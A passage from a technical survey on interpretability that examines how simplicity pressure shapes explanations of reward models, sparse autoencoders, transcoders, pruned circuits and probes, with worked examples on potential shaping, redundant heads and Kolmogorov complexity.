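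Some of the disagreement is probably noise. When the same language model applied the same principle twice and judged it relevant both times, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. Votes from different models matched less often, 72.2% of the time, so the wording of a principle doesn't fully determine how a model interprets it.

Limiting the lists to 30 principles also failed to keep them general. In one run, the typical principle applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). A principle that narrow does little more than restate an example, like a transcoder latent that memorizes one input. Averaged over all runs, majority-vote accuracy fell from 69.5% on the training pairs to 60.7% on new ones.

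Clifford and colleagues also prove that a size limit can favor the wrong kind of rule. If the real rule is a majority vote among 29 principles, a decision tree that reproduces it exactly needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, end points. A tree that checks the principles in order and obeys the first relevant one needs only 59. Limiting the tree's size to keep it readable therefore pushes it towards a ranking of principles, even when people were weighing them all. This may be why the single tree does worst in the table. The bias depends on the format, though, since a majority vote can be described in a few words of English.

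### What refinement changed

ICAI+ tests candidate principles early and discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong. It shows borderline principles to a language model, along with cases where they succeeded and failed, and asks it to rewrite them. Accuracy rose by almost four points with majority vote and by one point with the judge.

After this, the judge and the majority vote were almost equally accurate but still disagreed on about 22% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. A developer could therefore replace the judge with a transparent vote with little loss of accuracy, but the vote would not explain what the judge does.

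The rewritten principles are often longer. One original principle favored bullet points, while a rewritten one favors specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Both kinds of list have 30 entries, so the extra words don't count toward the limit. In a separate test with ten principles at a time, rewritten principles did better than ones that had been filtered but not rewritten. This suggests that stating the exceptions helped, although the rewriting changed other things too.

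Refinement barely improved agreement between language models on what a principle means, from 72.2% to 73.0%. Different lists can also be about equally accurate. On one dataset, original ICAI lists from two language models reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. The first list had principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the second had principles about cash flow and inviting the user to say more.

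These ambiguities affect training as well as explanation, because developers now also use written criteria, called rubrics, as the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that ambiguous wording in a rubric affects how well this training works.

### Testing reasons on the reward model

RewardExplainer explains a trained reward model instead of the data. It takes two responses that the reward model has scored and proposes short reasons why one scored higher, each describing a single behaviour. For each reason, another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The edits are meant to leave the rest of each response unchanged.

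He and colleagues first trained three small language models to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, then trained them to prefer reasons that had passed both tests. The table shows the percentage of reasons that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with ranges covering the three models.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainers before feedback | Explainers after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6 | 31.8–33.0 | 44.4–48.4 |
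| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 35.0 | 25.5–27.7 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 35.9–39.9 | 42.9–45.3 |

Feedback from the reward model helped in every case, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one test. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests.

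One of the paper's examples shows how much a successful reason can leave unexplained. The reward model gave two responses to a question about why waves are always on land scores of 4.63 and −4.16. The proposed reason was that the higher-scoring response invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered that response's score by 0.31, less than 4% of the gap. Adding an invitation to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 2.47, but the edit also deleted an odd question about water waves on the moon, which may account for some of the gain.

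Testing reasons one at a time can also reject true ones when they are redundant, just as pruning can drop a redundant attention head. If a reward model gives a single bonus for clear structure to any response with bullet points or headings, removing the bullet points from a response that has both doesn't change its reward, so the test wrongly rejects bullet points as a reason.

Even so, incomplete reasons can be useful. In another example, the reward model gave two wrong answers to a simple equation scores that differed by 2.42, with the higher score going to the one that showed its steps. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered that answer's score by 3.59, more than the original gap. The reward model seems to reward the appearance of careful work even when the algebra is wrong.

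He and colleagues used reasons like this to write training examples that discourage six superficial preferences in RM-Mistral-7B. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the reasons account for only a small part of the improvement.

### Reward models built from sparse features

Another approach is to build the explanation into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a language model off halfway through, pass its activations through the encoder of a TopK SAE, and compute the reward as

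r = Σ zᵢ wᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i (zero for all but the K most active) and wᵢ is its learned weight. The formula is exactly how the model computes its score, so there is no separate copy that could be wrong about this last step.

This readability did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with more parameters. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. In a smaller version, raising K from 48 to 240 increased the score only from 62.0 to 62.9. Strong sparsity did little harm here, but the scores are also almost no help in deciding how many latents an explanation needs.

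The formula becomes an explanation in words only once the latents have names. GPT-4o named each latent based on texts that activated it. It linked one latent to ethical considerations, but the example texts include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who raised that latent's weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward polite endings. A latent could also fail to activate on some texts that fit its name, since ordinary SAEs tend to absorb general features into specific ones. The formula also doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the activations.

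Related methods use sparse features at different stages. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small scoring layer on selected latents from an existing language model. For a dataset about truthfulness, the latents included one for untrue remarks and another for jokes and pranks. *SAFER* (2025) applies an SAE to a finished reward model to find features related to safety, then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean the training data.

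Selecting features by reward can also lead researchers to misname them. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward attempts at reasoning. Some latents separated the two groups well, but the researchers concluded that these latents mostly reflected whether the answer was complete, so calling them features of good reasoning would be misleading. A simple classifier could partly separate the groups using only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the final answer was in a box. The boxed answer appeared in 99% of high-reward attempts and 69% of low-reward ones.

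Some reward models may not have a short description in terms of familiar concepts. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the direction that raises a model's reward with directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and helpfulness. In a Skywork model based on Llama, the closest concept was agreement, with a cosine similarity of 0.340. In ArmoRM, no concept had a similarity above 0.080.

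ArmoRM scores responses on 19 objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction. Nadaf used the average of the 19, which may hide a close match between a concept and one objective. The result is therefore evidence against summarizing ArmoRM with one concept, but a short list that varied with the prompt might still work.

Nadaf also found that splitting a reward into a sum of direct contributions doesn't reveal which parts of the network cause it. On one pair of responses, the last MLP made the largest direct contribution to the Skywork model's score, but swapping activations in the first MLP had the largest effect. The rankings by direct contribution and by swapping effect never agreed well on the pairs tested. The test used only one pair for each of three qualities per model, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

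### Simplifying a reward without changing what it favors

Lists of principles and sparse sums become shorter by dropping things that may matter. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, avoid this by choosing the simplest reward from a set that all rank behaviour in the same way. Their rewards apply to an agent that moves between states, such as squares on a grid. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, they replace the reward r with

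r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns each state a number called its potential, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This change is called potential shaping.

Suppose an agent moves from a start square to a middle square and then to a goal, with γ = 0.5. A learned reward gives 1 for the first move and −1 for the second, so it seems to penalize reaching the goal. If Φ is −2 for the middle square and 0 for the others, the first reward becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−2) − 0 = 0, and the second becomes −1 + 0 − (−2) = 1. The new rewards make it obvious that the agent earns its reward by reaching the goal. The discounted total is 0.5 in both versions.

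The totals match because each move adds γΦ(s′) and the next move subtracts the same amount after discounting. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(start) is left, and the agent's choices can't affect that. Potential shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all strategies, even if the rules for moving between states change.

Jenner and Gleave search for the potential that makes the rewards either as sparse as possible, using an L1 penalty or a logarithmic version of it, or as smooth as possible over time. An exact transformation of this kind can't change which strategy is best, however strong the preference for simplicity. In a 10 by 10 grid, the method recovered something close to a simple goal reward from three confusing versions of that reward.

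Potential shaping doesn't preserve the reward for each move or how easy the reward is to learn from. A training procedure might succeed with one version of the reward and fail with the other, even though both have the same best strategy. The simplified reward also doesn't describe how a network computed the original.

The method did less well on rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations. In the grid, these still looked noisy afterwards. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards contained real errors, because potential shaping would have removed the noise if it were only a complicated way of writing the true reward. A method that looked for a short approximation might have hidden those errors.

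The guarantee helps little with the reward models described above, which score a whole response at once. If the response is treated as a single move from the prompt to a final state with a potential of 0, shaping only subtracts Φ(prompt) from the score. That amount is the same for every response to the prompt, so the difference between any two responses is as hard to explain as before.

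## What the cases share and where they differ

All nine kinds of explanation are under pressure to be short, but their length is measured in different units. Each measure also leaves something out, which a method can use or get wrong without making the explanation count as longer.

| Explanation | What the penalty counts | What stays free | Typical error | Test that reveals the error | Did researchers know the true mechanism? |
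|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified copies | Directions or groups kept | Mistakes on inputs outside the sample | Coarse features replace exact ones | New patterns of input | Partly |
| Extracts | Words selected | Where the selected words stand | A code for the label, or one clue out of many | Predicting the label from the other words | Only in toy examples |
| Written reasoning | Tokens | Computation the model doesn't write down | The text omits a cue that changed the answer | Adding a cue to the prompt | No |
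| Probes | The probe's complexity | Whether the network uses the property | Missed properties, or properties the network ignores | Changing the activations | Partly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Active latents | The directions of the latents | General features with exceptions | Comparison with a probe, then ablation | Only for artificial activations |
| Transcoders | Active latents | Writing to extra layers (almost free) | Skipped steps or memorized inputs | Changing intermediate values | In hand-built networks |
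| Pruned circuits | Components or connections | How the circuit behaves when damaged | Missing backups | Removing the same parts from circuit and model | In compiled programs |
| Weight decomposition | Parts needed for each input | How the parts combine | Lookup tables or missing backups | Searching for the most harmful removals | In toy networks |
| Principles for reward models | Number of principles | How long each principle is and how to weigh it | A list that doesn't settle the decision | Applying the same list in different ways | No |

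Most of these tests change or remove something and compare the results. None measures fit on familiar inputs, which is the score most methods optimize. When an explanation of a hand-built network fails a test, researchers can say exactly which step it leaves out. In GPT-2 or Gemma, a failed test shows that something is wrong with the explanation, but usually not what the right one would be.

In the loan example, the shallow explanation won once λ exceeded its extra error divided by the length it saved. The table suggests four situations in which this happens too easily:

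- The penalty misses part of the cost, so the shallow explanation seems to save more length than it does.
- The inputs don't include the cases where the shallow explanation fails, so its extra error looks like zero.
- The mechanism is redundant, so the extra error on ordinary inputs really is zero.
- λ is too high, or a fixed budget is smaller than the mechanism.

### Uncounted costs

An unpenalized part of an explanation does harm only if it can do the work of the penalized parts. The position of a selected word can encode the label, so a one-word extract can replace a whole paragraph of evidence. A cross-layer latent can write both the intermediate values and the final answer, so it can replace a second step.

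In both cases that allow a clean comparison, preventing the method from lowering its penalty through a shortcut helped. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, kept the step that the cross-layer version skipped. For SAEs, a coding scheme that accounted for the hierarchy of features favored the correct latents over the absorbed version.

But a simplicity penalty can lead to an error even when it leaves no complexity uncounted. An L0 penalty on connections, for example, counts every connection and still favors dropping a backup head. Uncounted complexity also doesn't always lead to an error. A reasoning model can always compute something without writing it down, yet ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning with no loss of faithfulness.

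### Inputs that don't separate the candidates

The bracket-matching copies looked almost perfect until the test included new patterns. Hadad and colleagues' proven circuits avoid this weakness within the range of inputs the proof covers. They were only slightly larger than circuits chosen by sampling, so a small increase in size was enough once the test could detect what was missing.

Even a complete set of inputs may not be enough to identify how a network works. The cross-layer transcoder skipped a step even though it was trained on every possible input. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in a tiny XOR network. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

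### Redundant mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that simplicity can't settle the case where either of two heads is enough on its own. Swapping the heads leaves the model unchanged, so any simplicity measure that treats them alike must give both one-head circuits the same score. Changing the heads' outputs does settle the case.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" on half of the inputs, and each head outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". We compare each circuit with the model in five equally weighted conditions: no change, head A forced to 0 or 1, and head B forced to 0 or 1. Forcing a head can't change the output of a circuit that leaves it out.

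| Circuit | Error with no change | Average error over all five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Either head alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither head | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If each head adds λ to the score, a one-head circuit wins the ordinary comparison at any λ between 0 and 0.5. With all five conditions, the complete circuit wins whenever λ is below 0.2.

The paper concludes that a simplicity penalty is reasonable when several explanations fit because the evidence is thin, but that researchers need to test the network further when several fit because it has more than one sufficient pathway. Such testing is hard in a large model, because a backup pathway may work only in some contexts and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

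The circuits for living and non-living nouns had no compact backup. Repeated searches for them agreed more closely than repeated Edge Pruning searches did on other tasks, though the two studies varied different things between searches. These circuits still did badly on proper nouns, so another source of error remained even without a compact backup.

### Budgets below the true complexity

The clearest evidence about budgets comes from the SAEs trained on artificial activations, which recovered every feature when the budget equaled the true L0 and none when it was less than half the true L0. In written reasoning, too, the tightest limit reduced monitorability the most.

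Some errors remain even when the budget is sufficient. No sparsity setting removed absorption from the SAEs for language models, because absorption shortens the explanation even when the budget allows a longer one. Researchers also rarely know how large the mechanism is, so they usually can't set the budget to match it.

### Explanations with too many parts

Some shallow explanations have too many parts rather than too few. A transcoder that adds numbers with a lookup table omits the general rule, yet it has more parts than the rule would need. A table for adding two final digits has 100 entries. Only one is active for any given sum, so L0 is 1 and the other 99 add nothing to the penalty. Feature splitting is similar, as are the reward-model principles that applied to hardly any training pairs. A penalty on the size of the whole explanation would discourage such fragments, whereas a stronger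 penalty on the parts active for each input could encourage them.

Probes can be wrong even though they don't describe a mechanism. The linear probe for black and white discs produced a false negative on the Othello network. The probe with no penalty made the opposite error on Llama-2, finding a direction that the model didn't use. The errors therefore don't all favour shallow explanations, and more simplicity pressure sometimes corrects them.

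### Length depends on the language

An explanation that is short in one language may be long in another. Kolmogorov complexity is the usual way to define length without relying on a particular language. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K_U(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U output x, where U is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer.

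This still depends on U, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a short proof. To run a program for V on U, we put an interpreter for V in front of it, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the reverse bound, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

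The constant c hardly matters when x is long. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*. Explanations for people are much shorter. If two explanations differ by d bits in one language, the theorem guarantees the same order in another language only if d is greater than 2c. With c = 300, the gap has to exceed 600 bits, but the two accounts in the loan example differed by 60.

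The constant can also be as large as we like. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to favor any chosen string by copying an existing language but letting one very short program stand for the long program that produces the string. In the same way, any explanation, true or false, can be made very short by choosing a suitable language.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. "All emeralds are green" sounds simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only because English has a basic word for green. The Othello network is a real example of the same symmetry. Defining "black" in terms of "mine" and "yours" takes an XOR, and so does defining "mine" in terms of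 "black" and "white". Neither vocabulary is simpler in itself, so researchers had to examine the activations to find out which one the network used.

A standard reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice is a problem only for short sequences, and that we can make any sequence long by first writing down what we already know. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a bound that supports this. Suppose a predictor averages over many hypotheses and gives hypothesis i the weight w(i). Its total loss in bits is at most that of hypothesis i plus −log₂ w(i), however long the sequence. If an awkward language makes the right hypothesis 300 bits longer and so divides its weight by 2³⁰⁰, the bound rises by only 300 bits, which is a small amount per prediction when the sequence is long.

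But this reply concerns predictions. Two explanations that predict the same outputs gain equally from every observation, so an initial preference for one of them never fades. Running insertion sort and merge sort on more lists can't correct a language that favors the wrong one. In practice, the reply also faces the problem that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg, following Hilary Putnam, shows this by constructing, for any computable predictor, a sequence in which each next bit is one the predictor considers no more than 50% likely. Neth adds that computable approximations to the ideal method don't always converge with one another.

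### What the formal accounts prove

Several recent papers try to make the search for good explanations precise. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows why this requires fixing a level of detail. The two sorting programs are the same if they are described only as "list in, sorted list out". The paper proves that if researchers can pick any level when comparing two models with the same outputs, all non-minimal circuits for those models count as equivalent, however they work. Fixing the level avoids this, but one circuit may then have several valid interpretations at different levels.

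Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework of explanatory virtues gives definitions and a scoring guide but no theorems. It assumes that properties valued in the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data, make an explanation more likely to be true. It distinguishes three kinds of simplicity, measured by the number of entities, the number of bits, and the length of the shortest program. These measures can rank explanations differently, as they do for an SAE with a separate latent for every text.

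One of the virtues they rate most highly is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small edit raises

log(accuracy) − complexity

This would not rule out an incomplete circuit. If accuracy covers only ordinary outputs, the circuit with head A alone is hard to vary, because removing A ruins accuracy and adding B increases complexity without improving accuracy. Their measure of co-explanation, which is meant to reward accounting for many observations together, has a similar gap. It takes the log-probability of all the observations together and subtracts the log-probability of each one separately. A perfect lookup table and a perfect general rule both give every observation a probability of 1, so both score 0.

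Gauderis and colleagues define compositional description length as the total number of bits needed to describe how a model's parts connect, what each part does, and how to translate the parts into human terms. They prove that this total is never less than the length of the shortest statement of the explanation. But the total is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't necessarily shorten that statement.

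They also show that restructuring a model lowers the total penalty exactly when it reduces the penalty for describing the parts by at least as much as it increases the penalty for translating them. This follows almost directly from the definition. To guarantee a lower total without measuring the translation penalty, they assume a code in which a shorter description is never harder to interpret. The proof doesn't supply such a code, and finding one is the difficult part.

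The worked example is a small classifier of animals and colors. With 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in its diagram, one undivided block takes 2,096 bits and a version with separate pathways takes 1,744. This ranking depends on how many bits are assigned to each part. With 75 bits for each box or wire instead of 16, the undivided block would be slightly smaller, at 2,273 bits compared with 2,275.

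They require explanations to be faithful, so they don't prove that short explanations are faithful. They also point out that under a strict requirement, where each component's replacement has to match that component, the explanation can't represent a mechanism spread over several components. If only the whole has to match, the parts of the explanation may correspond to nothing in the model.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study SAEs and transcoders as replacements for parts of a model. For one layer at a time, their software proves an upper bound δ on the error in any number in the replacement's output. The bound holds for every activation in a box around those that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. The proof doesn't yet cover a whole language model, and despite the paper's title, it doesn't show that faithful replacements are impossible.

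They found large gaps, especially in later layers. Features were also unstable. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. In the worst layer of GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym lowered this overlap from 1 to 0.27. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of these small rewordings.

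Retraining one SAE with the proof method in the loop cut δ by about 90% and left 81% fewer features active. Sparsity and a close match therefore didn't conflict here, at least compared with the original SAE. But a small δ doesn't show that the features are right. Absorption can leave an SAE's reconstruction perfect, so even δ = 0 would not reveal it. Ladner and Althoff similarly warn that a faithful replacement with too few features might never represent an unsafe feature.
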